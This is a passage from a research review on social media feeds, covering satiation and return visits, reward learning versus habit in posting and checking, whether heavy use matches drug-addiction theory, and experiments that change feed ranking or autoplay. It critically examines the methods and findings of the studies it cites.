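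The rise might also occur because bored viewers leave. Suppose one viewer starts a session with an interest of 0.9 and another with 0.5, and both lose 0.1 in the first ten minutes. If the second then leaves, average interest among those still watching has risen from 0.7 to 0.8, although both viewers' interest fell. Records that include only current viewers can make a feed look more rewarding over time than it is for anyone.

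The outside comparisons don't help much. Taobao's data consist of adverts shown and clicked, so its flat curve may reflect the kind of data more than any difference between shopping and videos. Xu and colleagues note that their peaks are close to the 5.63 minutes that students watched videos in an earlier study, but those videos were lectures.

Even if the curve is accurate, a benefit that peaks within seven minutes and then declines is better evidence for satiation than for addiction, since a reward that never satiated would show no decline. Many ordinary pleasures take a few minutes to build, and the early rise could be the same immersion that Woolley and Sharif describe. To find addiction in the economists' sense, researchers would need to show that watching more this week makes people want to watch more next week. Xu and colleagues do suggest that their method could be used commercially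 to find the point where users get tired and schedule videos so that they don't reach it.

### Coming back the next day

A person can tire of a feed quickly and still use it a lot. Someone who gets bored after ten minutes but opens the app twelve times a day watches for two hours in total, which is more than someone who watches for 90 minutes in a single daily session.

Repetition seems to affect whether people return as well as how long they stay. *Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation* used records from Kuaishou and a music service to measure how repetitive a person's viewing or listening was each day. A person who views 20 videos from only three categories has a repeat rate of 20/3, or 6.67. People with higher repeat rates were less likely to come back the next day, at nearly every level of activity. This doesn't prove that repetition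 drove them away, since people already losing interest in an app might also explore less of it.

Longer sessions don't necessarily make users more likely to return. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) describes two tests on a Chinese video platform with tens of millions of users, in which researchers adjusted the recommender's training data to account for users' hesitation. More people came back the next day, and average retention over seven days rose by 0.67% in one test and 0.36% in the other. According to the paper, a shorter session may leave out only moments of indecision that added nothing for the user. A platform that wants people to return may therefore benefit from letting some sessions end sooner.

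## Is posting and checking driven by reward or by habit?

People who open an app many times a day may still find it rewarding each time, or they may have formed a habit that no longer depends much on reward. Researchers have mostly tested this with posts, because platforms record when each post appeared and how many likes it got. If likes, rather than habit, drive posting, people should post sooner when they get more likes instead of keeping to their usual pace.

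### Likes and the pace of posting

Lindström, Bellander and colleagues ran the first large test, using 1,046,857 posts by 4,168 people (*A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, 2021). About half used Instagram, and the rest used forums about men's fashion, women's fashion or gardening.

The researchers adapted a model of how fast a rat presses a lever when it can press at any time. In their version, a post earns likes but also has two costs. Posting again quickly takes effort, and waiting means missing out on likes. The prediction error after each post is

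δ = R − C/τ − R̄τ

where R is the number of likes, τ is the time since the previous post, C is the user's sensitivity to effort, and R̄ is the average net reward per day that the user has come to expect.

Suppose C is 4 and R̄ is 1. The two costs add up to 5 with a gap of one day, 4 with a gap of two days and 5 with a gap of four, so two days is best. If R̄ rises to 4, each day of waiting adds 4 to the total instead of 1, and the best gap falls to one day. The simulated user finds its pace by trial and error, without doing this calculation.

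The model fitted the posting of about 70% of the Instagram users better than a constant average pace did. Their gaps between posts were 18% (about eight hours) shorter when the model estimated their reward rate as high rather than low. On the forums, gaps were 8 to 18% shorter.

These records can't establish that likes caused the faster posting. A person on holiday, for example, may take better photos, get more likes and also post more often. Lindström and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted for 25 minutes. The likes supposedly came from other participants, but the researchers set them at random, from 0 to 9 per post in one half of the session and from 10 to 19 in the other. People waited 10.9% longer between posts in the half with fewer likes, so likes do affect posting, but the effect was small given that the average number of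 likes was about two-thirds lower.

Likes may also satiate. Instagram users with more followers seemed to get less value from each like, and Lindström and colleagues suggest they may have habituated. In the experiment, too, people with more Instagram followers responded less to likes. Neither result suggests that likes stay equally rewarding, though popular users may have differed from others to begin with.

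### Adding habit to the model

A model that assumes people post at a constant pace is easy to outperform. In *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026) added habit as an alternative and compared seven models on Twitter users who had taken an online wellbeing survey. They explored data from 1,138 users, publicly registered their analysis plan, and then repeated the analysis on another 1,558 users. The typical user posted about every two days and got about one like per post.

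Two of the models assumed a constant or gradually changing posting pace. A habit model predicted that users would keep posting at their recent average pace, regardless of likes. Two reward models predicted faster posting when expected likes rose, and one of them used separate learning rates for good and bad surprises. The last two models combined reward with habit, again with one or two reward learning rates.

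A model combining habit and reward fitted best in both groups. It gives each user a habit weight between 0 and 1. For example, if someone has lately posted every two days but would post daily based on likes alone, a habit weight of 0.75 would put their next post an average of 1.75 days after their last.

Even the best of the seven models could be wrong, so Turner and colleagues also looked for a pattern that only reward learning should produce. They compared the likes on each post with the average for the previous ten, and checked whether people posted again sooner when a post beat that average. In data simulated from the three models without reward learning, the extra likes made no difference. In the real data, people did post again sooner (β = −0.031), which counts against all three models. The effect was also larger than in data simulated from the combined models (−0.011 and −0.016), so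 even the best model probably understates reward learning. The researchers did not preregister this test.

The negative β could also have arisen without any learning. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that people who post too often may get fewer likes per post. If so, a post that follows a long silence will tend to get more likes than usual, and the next gap will tend to be shorter simply because the silence was unusually long. The simulations can't rule this out, because the models assume that likes don't depend on the gap. The meme experiment avoids the problem because the researchers assigned the likes at random.

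All the effects are very small. The last column below is β squared, which is roughly the share of variation each relationship accounts for.

| Relationship among the 1,558 users | β | Variation accounted for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More likes than expected, shorter next gap | −0.031 | 0.1% |
| Longer average gap, lower habit weight | −0.108 | 1.2% |
| Greater age, higher habit weight | 0.062 | 0.4% |

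A post's surprising success therefore barely helps predict when its author will post again. This is partly because people post when something happens to them, which makes the gaps between posts erratic. The sample also left out anyone with fewer than 80 posts in the year studied, so it would miss people who gave up because nobody liked their posts.

Frequent posters relied more on habit, while younger people and women relied more on reward. The difference between men and women was about a tenth of a standard deviation and was significant only in a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in one predicted direction. *Youths’ sensitivity to social media feedback* (da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues, 2024) supports the age difference. Among 16,613 Instagram users, adolescents were more sensitive to likes than adults, and in an experiment with 194 people, a drop in likes affected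 adolescents' mood more than adults'.

In Turner and colleagues' study, users' wellbeing was unrelated to how much they relied on habit or how fast they learned from likes. But the questionnaire measured happiness, so this result offers little evidence about distress or loss of control.

"Habit" in these models means only that a person's recent pace of posting predicts the gap before their next post. A teacher who deliberately tweets a chess puzzle every Monday and a journalist who posts more throughout an election campaign would both look habitual. Researchers need other evidence to show that posting is automatic.

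### Regular posters who don't respond to likes

Anderson and Wood (2023), in *Social Motivations’ Limited Influence on Habitual Behavior*, asked 121 people whether they posted on Facebook "automatically" or "without thinking". The participants then added a blank profile as a friend, and for a week coders used it to check the participants' posts about every 15 minutes during the day. People with weak posting habits posted again sooner when their last post had received more "like" and "love" reactions. Reactions made no reliable difference to how soon people with strong habits posted again, although these people said they cared about reactions at least as much as the others did and expected to post more after positive ones.

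Anderson and Wood found a similar pattern when they reanalysed Instagram data that Lindström and colleagues had used. Likes sped up posting mainly among people who posted infrequently.

One objection is that experienced posters have less to learn. Someone who has posted 500 photos knows roughly how many likes to expect, so one unpopular photo gives them little reason to change. They might still be posting for the likes, and might quit if the likes stopped permanently. Anderson and Wood tried adding up reactions over five posts, which would be a better test, but few people posted that often in a week and the results were hard to interpret. Turner and colleagues provide some evidence against the objection, since frequent posters on Twitter did not learn from likes more slowly overall. In the model with two learning rates, however, frequent posters adjusted less when likes fell short of expectations.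 This resembles Redish's simulated gamblers, who learn from wins and disregard losses. But the model with a single learning rate fitted the larger group better.

Habitual posters may also be posting for a reward other than likes, such as the pleasure of talking about themselves. A devaluation test would need to make the whole activity less rewarding, and getting few likes on a post doesn't do that.

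If cues trigger habits, changing the cues should disrupt those habits. On 20 April 2007, Facebook made friends' posts more prominent and began prompting users to say how they were or what they were doing. Anderson and Wood compared the month before with the month after for 5,319 users. They estimate that gaps between posts became about 10% shorter for people who posted weekly but 43% longer for people who posted daily. The daily posters returned to their old pace in the following months. Anderson and Wood found no such difference between the two groups around three later dates when the design hadn't changed.

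The figure for daily posters is uncertain because it comes from extending a straight line far beyond most of the data. The average user had posted only 15 times in the previous six months, whereas a daily poster would have posted 180 times. On that line, only people with more than about 60 posts slowed down at all. The interaction between past posting and the redesign also explained only about 0.03% of the variation in gaps.

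Research on television gives a clearer example of habit overriding intention. *Habits and the electronic herd* (Anderson and Wood, 2020) describes a study in which students said how much TV news they intended to watch over the coming week, then reported each day whether they had watched. Those with weak habits did roughly what they intended. Those who habitually watched in a particular place, such as their bedroom, watched about the same amount whatever they had intended.

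### Checking the phone

Checking an app is more likely to be a habit than writing a post, because checking is quick, frequent and requires no ideas. *From screen time to daily rhythms* reports that among 1,797 German adults, most phone sessions lasted under seven minutes and people rarely used an app for more than two minutes at a time. Satiation has little time to build up during such a short check.

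App logs show how often people check, but it is harder to tell from them whether people check out of habit. *Quantifying digital habits* (2025) compared a standard habit questionnaire with six weeks of tracked use for 6,816 people on six platforms. Facebook use scored higher on the questionnaire than established benchmarks for smoking. But scores correlated only 0.28 to 0.32 with actual use, so they explained at most about a tenth of its variation. Past sessions and hours predicted future use at least 64% better than the questionnaire did.

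This makes logs the better tool for forecasting use, but it doesn't prove that the use is habitual, because people who enjoy an app will probably also use it next week much as they did last week. The correlations may be weak because people are poor judges of their own habits, or because habit and frequency are partly separate. Someone can check an app twice a day without thinking, while another person checks it thirty times a day for work.

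A checking habit is different from a compulsion. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) found that familiar cues activate habitual responses regardless of a person's goals, but that people can also carry out those responses while pursuing their goals. *When Digital Connectivity Drivers Meet Digital Disconnection* used separate questions to measure habitual checking, which is automatic and happens with little awareness, and compulsive checking, which feels urgent and hard to control. The two correlated at about 0.67 in samples of young people in the United States and Indonesia, but the American sample scored slightly higher on habitual checking and the Indonesian sample scored higher on compulsive checking.

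### How long a habit can outlast its reward

The combined model can show how long repetition might continue after a reward has weakened. Suppose the person who posts every two days gets fewer and fewer likes, until likes alone would justify a post only every four days. With a habit weight of 0.75, the next gap averages 2.5 days. The habit then adapts slowly. If each new gap moves the habitual pace a tenth of the way towards that gap, the pace takes about 27 posts, or eleven weeks, to get halfway from two days to four.

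During those weeks, the person's records would show frequent posting even though the reward no longer justified it, so repetition does not prove that a reward fails to satiate.

The person in the example eventually reaches a gap of four days because reward still has some influence. The old pace would last forever only if the habit weight were 1. Real habits don't seem to protect a platform forever either. MySpace was the world's most popular networking site in 2008, but Anderson and Wood's review cites surveys of about 450 Microsoft employees in which its numbers of users and daily users both fell between 2008 and 2011.

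Reward also matters when a habit is forming. According to the same review, habits develop more readily when rewards are valuable, unexpected and intermittent. An unpredictable feed could therefore help create a checking habit, even though good and bad surprises cancel out in the value the user learns.

### From posting to watching

Most of this evidence is about posting, but people spend most of their time on feeds watching or reading. Likes come from other people, often hours after the post, and many users get only one or two, whereas a video is rewarding while it plays and the recommender can supply another immediately. We therefore can't infer from the weak effect of likes on posting how strongly good videos affect scrolling. Much of the data is also old. The Facebook redesign dates from 2007, and the tweets Turner and colleagues studied date from between 2011 and 2020.

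*Beyond Active and Passive Social Media Use*, Ian Anderson's 2024 dissertation, reports an experiment in which 320 people scrolled through sets of tweets that varied in how interesting they were. Less habitual scrollers tended to linger on especially rewarding tweets, while habitual scrollers were relatively unaffected by how interesting a tweet was.

If this also happens on real feeds, the heaviest users would be the least responsive to what they are shown, which complicates the idea that a well-ranked feed holds them by constantly rewarding them. Their viewing time would also be a poorer guide to what they like, because they would scroll past good and bad posts at much the same speed. A recommender that learns from how long people linger would therefore learn less from them.

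## Does heavy use show the marks of addiction?

Habit could explain why someone opens TikTok forty times a day without much enjoying it, but so could addiction. A leading theory of drug addiction makes predictions about wanting and liking, which researchers have begun to test on social media users.

Researchers have no official diagnosis of social media addiction to work from. *The Predictive Utility of Reward-Based Motives* (Wadsley, Covey and Ihssen, 2021) points out that the DSM-5, the American psychiatric manual, recognises only gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction, and recommends more research on internet gaming but not on social networking. The World Health Organization's ICD-11 doesn't list social media addiction either. The condition might still exist, but without agreed criteria the answer depends heavily on what researchers choose to measure.

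### How wanting can outgrow liking

In Robinson and Berridge's theory of incentive sensitisation, when a vulnerable person takes a drug repeatedly, with breaks between binges, their dopamine system starts to react more strongly to the drug and to anything associated with it. Dopamine produces wanting rather than liking, so the urges grow while the pleasure stays the same or fades. The change can last for years after the person stops, which would explain why people relapse long after withdrawal has ended.

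Sensitised wanting comes in bursts, usually when the person meets a cue. Flight attendants who smoke typically don't crave a cigarette mid-flight, but start to as landing approaches. The person may not be conscious of the wanting. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for salt water or another for a dose of cocaine too weak to feel. They said both were placebos, yet they pressed the cocaine button more.

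Robinson and Berridge proposed the incentive-sensitisation theory for drugs, but they now think some people also become sensitised to gambling, food or sex, citing brain scans that show unusually strong responses to the relevant cues. They also report that up to 45% of Parkinson's patients on certain dopamine drugs may develop strong new urges, for example to gamble, shop or use the internet. People can therefore develop an excessive desire for an ordinary activity, although in these patients a drug triggered it.

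Unpredictable rewards might increase wanting in a way similar to drugs. Rats are drawn more strongly to a cue that is followed by a reward half the time than to one that is always followed by a reward. An unpredictable feed might have the same effect on people, but this is still a hypothesis.

### Questionnaires borrowed from drug research

Most studies identify social media addiction with a questionnaire. The most widely used, the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale, has one question for each of six supposed components of addiction:

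- thinking about social media a lot (salience)
- using it to improve one's mood (mood modification)
- needing more and more of it (tolerance)
- feeling bad when unable to use it (withdrawal)
- letting it interfere with work or relationships (conflict)
- trying to cut down and failing (relapse)

*Maladaptive personality traits and their relations with online behavior* describes an Instagram version of the questionnaire, in which people answer each question on a scale from 1 ("very rarely") to 5 ("very often").

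Several of these components also describe enthusiasm. The best evidence of compulsive use is conflict and failed attempts to cut down. A keen runner may think about running at work, run to cheer up, run further each month and become irritable when injured. If she answered 5 to those four questions and 1 to the questions about conflict and failed attempts to cut down, she would score 22 out of 30. Someone who keeps trying to quit and whose marriage is suffering would score only 14 if they answered 5 to those two questions and 1 to the other four.

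Estimates of how many people are addicted vary accordingly. *The association between fear of missing out and social media addiction* cites an overall figure of about 24% of social media users. *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (Nature Asia, 2025) describes Anderson and Wood's survey of 380 American Instagram users, in which only 2% had symptoms that indicated a risk of addiction. More of them believed they were addicted, with 18% at least somewhat agreeing that they were and 5% substantially agreeing.

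Two per cent of 380 is about eight people, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 4%. The participants were also 44 years old on average. Natalia Martín-María, a psychologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025), considers their age the study's most important limitation and wants it repeated with people aged 12 to 30. Esther Rincón, another psychologist quoted there, says clinicians see very serious cases, including children who are failing at school. But patients usually come in about something other than Instagram, such as anxiety or depression, and the heavy use emerges later.

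### What the word "addiction" does

Anderson and Wood suspect that people call themselves addicted to social media partly because they see the term in the news. They found 4,383 American news articles from a three-year period that mentioned "social media addiction" and 50 that mentioned "social media habit".

They then ran an experiment with another 824 Instagram users. Half first reflected on their use as an addiction, and the other half went straight to the questions. The people who had thought about addiction felt less in control of their use and blamed both themselves and Instagram more for overusing it.

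The label may not be what made people feel less in control. The comparison group hadn't reflected on their use, and anyone who spends a few minutes thinking about wasted evenings might feel less in control afterwards. It would have been better to ask the comparison group to think about their use as a habit. The experiment also measured feelings, so it can't show whether the label changes how much people scroll. It does show that answers about losing control can shift within minutes, which is a problem for questionnaires that use such answers to detect addiction.

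### Surveys of wanting and liking

The best-known support for incentive sensitisation on social media is *A reward and incentive-sensitization perspective on compulsive use of social networking sites* (Ihssen and Wadsley, 2020), which combined three online surveys of 358 young adults, mostly students at Durham University. In two of the surveys, 240 people rated how strongly they wanted to use social media and how much they enjoyed it. The table shows how each rating correlated with their use.

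| Measure of use | Wanting | Liking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time spent per day | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Frequency of checking | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| Problematic use | 0.63 | −0.04 |

How much people liked using social media explained almost none of the variation in problematic use, and adding how much they wanted to use it explained another 43%. People who felt a stronger urge to check sites such as Facebook and Instagram when they saw the logos also reported more problematic use (a correlation of 0.44).

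The theory predicts this pattern, but overlap between the questions partly guarantees it. One wanting item was about needing to check social media before bed, and another was about a strong urge to check on waking. The problematic-use items included feeling restless after not checking for a while and wanting to spend more time on social media. Someone who agrees with the first pair will probably agree with the second, because both pairs cover much the same thing. The liking items were more general, such as whether social media makes the person happy. A single survey also can't show that wanting grew with use, which is the theory's central claim.

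Wadsley and colleagues later surveyed 411 young adults about why they used social media. The desire for social rewards, such as approval from others, best explained problematic use, though enjoyment also contributed. This suggests that some of social media's appeal comes from other people rather than from how the feed is ranked.

Wadsley and Ihssen (2022), in *The roles of implicit approach motivation and explicit reward*, also measured automatic approach, the tendency to move towards social media cues without deliberating. A stronger tendency was not associated with more problematic use, but stronger self-reported wanting was. If sensitised wanting can be unconscious, we would expect it to show in behaviour as well as in questionnaire answers.

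### Addictive patterns and later distress

Cohort studies, which follow the same people for years, provide better evidence that addiction questionnaires measure something important. Xiao, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors, Suicidal Ideation, and Mental Health*, followed 4,285 American children from the age of ten. Nearly a third reported increasingly addictive use of social media or phones from age 11. Children whose social media use became more addictive were 2.14 times as likely to show suicidal behaviour as those whose addictive use stayed low. About 5% of all the children showed such behaviour by the fourth year, according to NewYork-Presbyterian hospital. If the risk were 4% in the low group, it would be about 9% in the group whose use became more addictive.

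Total screen time at the start of the study was not associated with these outcomes. But the researchers measured screen time when the children were about ten and addictive use two to four years later, much closer to the outcomes. The result therefore doesn't show that addictive use matters and hours don't, although it is often interpreted that way. UCSF's *Yes Social Media Might Be Making Kids Depressed* (2025), which describes another analysis of the same national project, reports that children at about ten used social media for an average of seven minutes a day. Their screen time at that age is therefore a poor indicator of how much they used TikTok at thirteen.

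Other studies disagree about whether time spent on social media predicts later mental health. In the analysis UCSF describes, rises in social media use preceded rises in depressive symptoms, but rises in symptoms didn't precede rises in use. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* followed 1,195 Australian adolescents. Using social media for over two hours a day instead of under one was associated with about six more cases of high depressive symptoms per 100 people a year later. But *Does Time on Social Media Predict Later Mental Health* (Pedro, 2026) found that time on social media at age 15 did not independently predict anxiety or depression five years later among more than 3,000 Swedes. Any effect of time spent may be small or may fade.

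The most informative study of addictive patterns, by Jason Nagata and colleagues, followed 11,279 American adolescents through five yearly assessments. *Scientists expected social media to link to teen depression and anxiety alike* (Dolan, 2026) reports that in the middle teens, particularly among girls, a rise in an individual's problematic use tended to predict more depressive symptoms a year later, and more depressive symptoms predicted more problematic use. The study found no such cycle for anxiety. *Problematic Social Media Use Linked to Worsening of ADHD Symptoms* (HealthDay, 2026) describes a separate analysis in which years of unusually problematic use preceded more symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, particularly among boys.

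Few of these adolescents were close to addicted. Their average scores on the problematic-use questionnaire stayed between 1.86 and 2.10 on a scale from 1, "never", to 6, "very often". The questionnaire also overlaps with depression, because using social media to lift a bad mood raises the score. A girl who becomes depressed has more bad moods to lift, so her score may rise even if she finds it no harder to put the phone down. Nagata's team took the depression ratings from parents, which keeps a child's low mood from affecting both sets of answers, but the two measures still overlap.

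These cohort studies give good reason to ask young people whether they feel out of control, as well as how long they spend online. The studies don't test whether the desire to go online has grown stronger than the enjoyment of it.

### Working for TikTok

In *Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?*, Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues (2026) tested this directly by making people work for time on TikTok. In each round, participants could accept or refuse a challenge to click a mouse quickly. The easiest challenge required 30% of their top speed for 8 seconds, and the hardest required 90% for 17 seconds. Success earned two to five points. Anyone who refused waited for the same length of time and got one point. The researchers told participants that more points would buy more time on TikTok during a break, and that they would have magazines for the rest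 of the break, but everyone actually got the same amount of TikTok time.

The researchers then estimated three quantities for each person. In the model that fitted best, the value of a challenge is

SV = β_R R − β_E E²

where R is the number of points, E is the effort, and the two β values measure how much the person cares about each. The probability of accepting is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + SV))

Here α is the person's general readiness to accept challenges, which the researchers use to measure wanting. If a challenge has a value of zero, someone with an α of 0 accepts it half the time, and someone with an α of 1 accepts it 73% of the time.

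In the first experiment, 95 people aged 18 to 27 worked for access to TikTok in one session and to Netflix in another, about a week apart. They used TikTok on their own phones and watched one Netflix title of their choice on a tablet. Three times during each ten-minute break, they rated how pleasant it was.

The second experiment took place online with 235 TikTok users. Of these, 122 had agreed that they felt addicted to it and 113 had disagreed. They worked once for normal TikTok and once for TikTok in greyscale without sound. Before each task they scrolled for 90 seconds, so they knew what they were working for.

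| Comparison | Difference in wanting, in standard deviations | 95% interval | Evidence for no difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TikTok and Netflix | 0.09 | −0.10 to 0.28 | 2.9 to 1 |
| Normal and grey, silent TikTok | −0.01 | −0.13 to 0.12 | 6.6 to 1 |
| Felt addicted and did not | −0.16 | −0.40 to 0.08 | 1.5 to 1 |

The last column shows how many times likelier the data are if there is no difference than if there is one.

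None of the three comparisons showed a difference in wanting. The gap between wanting and liking was larger for TikTok than for Netflix, as the theory predicts, but only because people liked TikTok less. People who felt addicted did not have a larger gap than those who did not.

The addicted users were also no less sensitive to the loss of colour and sound. If anything, their wanting fell slightly while the other group's rose slightly. The data were about nine times more likely if the groups did not differ than if addicted users responded less, as the researchers had predicted. Scores on the Bergen scale were also unrelated to wanting, the gap between wanting and liking, and sensitivity to devaluation.

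Gunschera and colleagues conclude that problematic TikTok use probably doesn't work like drug addiction, but that people who feel unable to control their use may still need help.

### Did the task measure wanting?

The result for grey, silent TikTok casts doubt on the other results. People found it almost one standard deviation less pleasant than the normal version, but they worked just as hard for it. By the test used on rats, the whole sample was insensitive to devaluation, including the people who said they weren't addicted.

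A mundane explanation for why α didn't fall when TikTok became much worse is that the clicking task barely measured what TikTok was worth to participants. Refusing a challenge meant sitting idle for up to 17 seconds, so some people may have accepted because clicking was less boring. Others may have liked earning points. Participants did accept more often when a challenge offered more points or required less effort, but this shows only that they cared about points. A supporter of the addiction theory could argue instead that wanting persisted in everyone after liking fell, but habit is an unlikely explanation because participants had only just learned the task. If α doesn't fall when TikTok becomes much worse, it may also fail to show a real difference between TikTok and Netflix, or between people who are addicted and people who aren't.

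The main comparisons add to the problem by using only α. If points buy worse entertainment, each extra point should matter less, and some of that change would appear in β_R. Repeating the experiment with a worthless reward, such as a blank screen, would help, because if people still clicked as hard, the task would be at fault.

Netflix is also a debatable comparison because it recommends programmes and plays the next episode automatically, and such features supposedly help make TikTok addictive. If drinkers worked equally hard for beer and wine, that wouldn't show that neither was addictive. The comparison does count against the narrower claim that TikTok's design makes people want it more than other entertainment, though the evidence is weak, at roughly three to one. Participants could also open TikTok on their own phones as soon as the session ended, so they had little reason to work hard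 for a few minutes of it.

Another weakness is that the researchers formed the groups in the second experiment from responses to a single statement, "I feel addicted to TikTok". Among Anderson and Wood's Instagram users, symptoms appeared in at most one in nine of those who at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted and two in five of those who substantially agreed. If similar proportions applied here, only about 14 to 49 of the 122 people in the addicted group would have had symptoms. A real effect in so few people could easily disappear in the group average. The lack of any relationship with Bergen scores partly addresses this objection, but those scores also have problems.

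The group comparison was also imprecise. Its interval includes a difference in wanting of up to 0.4 standard deviations. Judging by the signs in the paper's other group comparisons, that difference would be in the direction the theory predicts.

Brain scans haven't settled whether heavy use resembles addiction. Kylie Falcione, a graduate student in media neuroscience quoted in Hamm's *Brain science, social media and a modern moral panic* (2025), says the neural mechanism looks the same in social media addiction and gambling. Gunschera and colleagues cite brain research that suggests otherwise.

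The two groups differed most clearly in liking. People who felt addicted enjoyed normal TikTok more than the others did, and their enjoyment fell further when it lost its colour and sound. Gunschera and colleagues think this contradicts incentive sensitisation, but Robinson and Berridge say the theory requires only that wanting grow out of proportion to liking, and that addicted people may enjoy their drug as much as ever. The result fits more easily with the simpler explanation that many people who call themselves addicted to TikTok enjoy it a great deal and use it more than they think they should. That could still be a self-control problem, but it would not require a change in the dopamine system.

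## Does changing the feed change how much people use it?

Changing the feed and seeing what people do is more direct than trying to measure something inside the user with questionnaires and clicking tasks. Researchers give a randomly chosen group a different feed, leave everyone else's alone, and compare how much time the two groups spend on their feeds. Because the groups are random, they should have similar tastes, moods and habits, so a difference too large to be luck must come from the feed.

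Guess and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment, on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. They moved some consenting users to a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. The change "substantially decreased" the time those users spent on the platforms, according to *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary from IDDP, a research institute at George Washington University.

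Three later experiments give more detail. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) replaced ranked posts with random ones on an Indian platform similar to TikTok. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) moved X users between ranked and chronological feeds, in both directions. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tried five new rankings, most of them designed to reduce political hostility.

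| Experiment | Change | People analysed | Period measured | Effect on use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kalra | Ranked to random | 231,814 | One month | −35%, about 5 minutes a day |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Chronological to ranked | 1,206 | Seven weeks | Engagement +0.14 standard deviations |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranked to chronological | 3,759 | Seven weeks | Engagement −0.06 standard deviations (not significant) |
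| Stray and colleagues | Ranked to five alternatives | 9,386 | Six months | Facebook −0.37, Reddit −0.20, X +0.32 minutes a day |

### Random posts

TipTop, the study's name for the platform in Kalra's experiment, has about 200 million users and normally ranks posts to maximise the time people spend on it. In February 2023, about two million users began receiving posts picked at random from everything available in their language, while six million kept the usual ranking. Neither group knew about the experiment. The figures in the table are for active users who read Hindi. In the first month, those with the usual ranking spent nearly seven hours on the platform, and those with random posts spent about two and a half hours less.

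The second group viewed only 14% fewer posts, so their time per post must have fallen by about a quarter. They were apparently also less interested in the posts they did see.

This is strong evidence that ranking increases use, but random posts are a very low baseline. A library that shelved its books at random would also lose visitors, even if none of them had been reading compulsively. Kalra argues that users value ranking because it saves them from searching for what they like.

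The differences between users fit that explanation fairly well. Kalra was mainly interested in abusive posts, especially those attacking India's Muslim minority. People who had previously seen the most abusive posts viewed 23% fewer posts of all kinds when their feed became random. Those who had seen the fewest did not cut back at all, although they now saw slightly more abuse than before. The people who left early were mostly those whose feed had stopped supplying what they came for. (What they came for may still have been bad for them or for other people.)

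Without ranking, people still spent about two-thirds as much time on TipTop. Some of that may have been habit, in which case a month may be too short to see the full effect.

### Chronological feeds

A chronological feed is a milder change than a random one, because people still see posts from accounts they chose to follow. But X's ranked feed also adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so turning it off changes the supply of posts as well as their order. Someone who follows forty accounts might read everything new in ten minutes and reach posts they have already seen. If they then close the app, it may be mostly because they ran out of new posts rather than because the order changed.

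Gauthier and colleagues found a clear effect on use only when they turned ranking on. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 82% of those who switched to the ranked feed said they used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who didn't switch. Among people who had been using the ranked feed, the figures were 79% for those who switched to the chronological feed and 81% for those who didn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

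The researchers suggest a reason why turning ranking off may have less effect than turning it on. The ranked feed led people to follow new accounts, particularly those of conservative activists, and they kept following them after ranking was turned off. Their unranked feeds therefore still included posts from accounts they had found through ranking. If this affects time spent on the platform as well as politics, experiments that turn ranking off will underestimate how much ranking contributed to that time.

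The evidence that the two effects on engagement differ is weak, though. Turning ranking on raised engagement by somewhere between 0.03 and 0.25 standard deviations, while the effect of turning it off was somewhere between a fall of 0.12 and a rise of 0.01. A rise of 0.10 from turning it on and a fall of 0.10 from turning it off would fit both results. The two groups also differed from the start, since ranking was X's default and the chronological users had opted out of it. The engagement index relied on users' own reports of their activity, so it can't be converted into minutes.

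### Rankings with other aims

Stray and colleagues recruited people who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a desktop computer and had them install a browser extension. The extension intercepted the top 30 to 50 items that each platform served, then reordered them, removed some or added others. One of the new rankings favoured posts that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and another inserted news from reliable outlets.

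The effects on time were tiny. People spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X, where four of the five rankings appeared to increase use. Changing a platform's ranking doesn't always reduce the time people spend there. X's own ranking may never have been the best one for holding people's attention, and the formula it published in 2026 doesn't reward viewing time alone.

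Piccardi and colleagues found the opposite in an earlier experiment on X, described in The Decoder. They also used a browser extension, and people who saw fewer hostile political posts spent slightly less time on the site. Their experiment lasted ten days and Stray's lasted six months, so people may have needed time to get used to a calmer feed. The new rankings also promoted different content, which could matter just as much.

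A small change to a feed can have a surprisingly large effect on how much people use it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a campaign that changed at most one recommendation in 400 on a video platform that serves the average user about 400 videos a day. In the week the campaign ran, total use rose by about 2% and use at night by nearly 15%. Some of the increase in engagement lasted for several weeks.

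If the number of videos rises in proportion to total use, a 2% increase is about eight extra videos a day from one changed recommendation. The researchers conclude that a one-time change of content can't fully explain the increase. The recommender may have learned from how people responded to the new video and changed what it showed them next. The rise in night use is more concerning than the rise in total use because many people would rather be asleep, but the figures don't measure how many of these users wanted to be.

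### Autoplay

Autoplay affects when people stop watching, but it doesn't change what the recommender picks. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) tested it on 76 fairly heavy Netflix users in the United States. When an episode ends, Netflix normally starts the next one after five seconds. Half of the participants turned autoplay off for 10 to 17 days, so they had to press a button to continue. The researchers compared everyone's viewing during the study with their viewing over the previous six months.

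Participants had been watching about 50 minutes a day in sessions of about 56 minutes. Turning autoplay off reduced daily viewing by 21 minutes and the average session by 17.6 minutes, compared with the group that kept it on. If an episode lasts 45 minutes, that is one fewer episode about every two and a half sessions. The pause between episodes grew by only 24 seconds, so nearly all the reduction came from episodes that people didn't start. The time between sessions did not change detectably, so autoplay seems to affect how long people stay rather than how soon they come back.

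Autoplay removes a stopping cue, and this is some of the most direct evidence that such cues matter. One participant noticed that having to reach for the remote also made them count episodes, and realised they were on the third.

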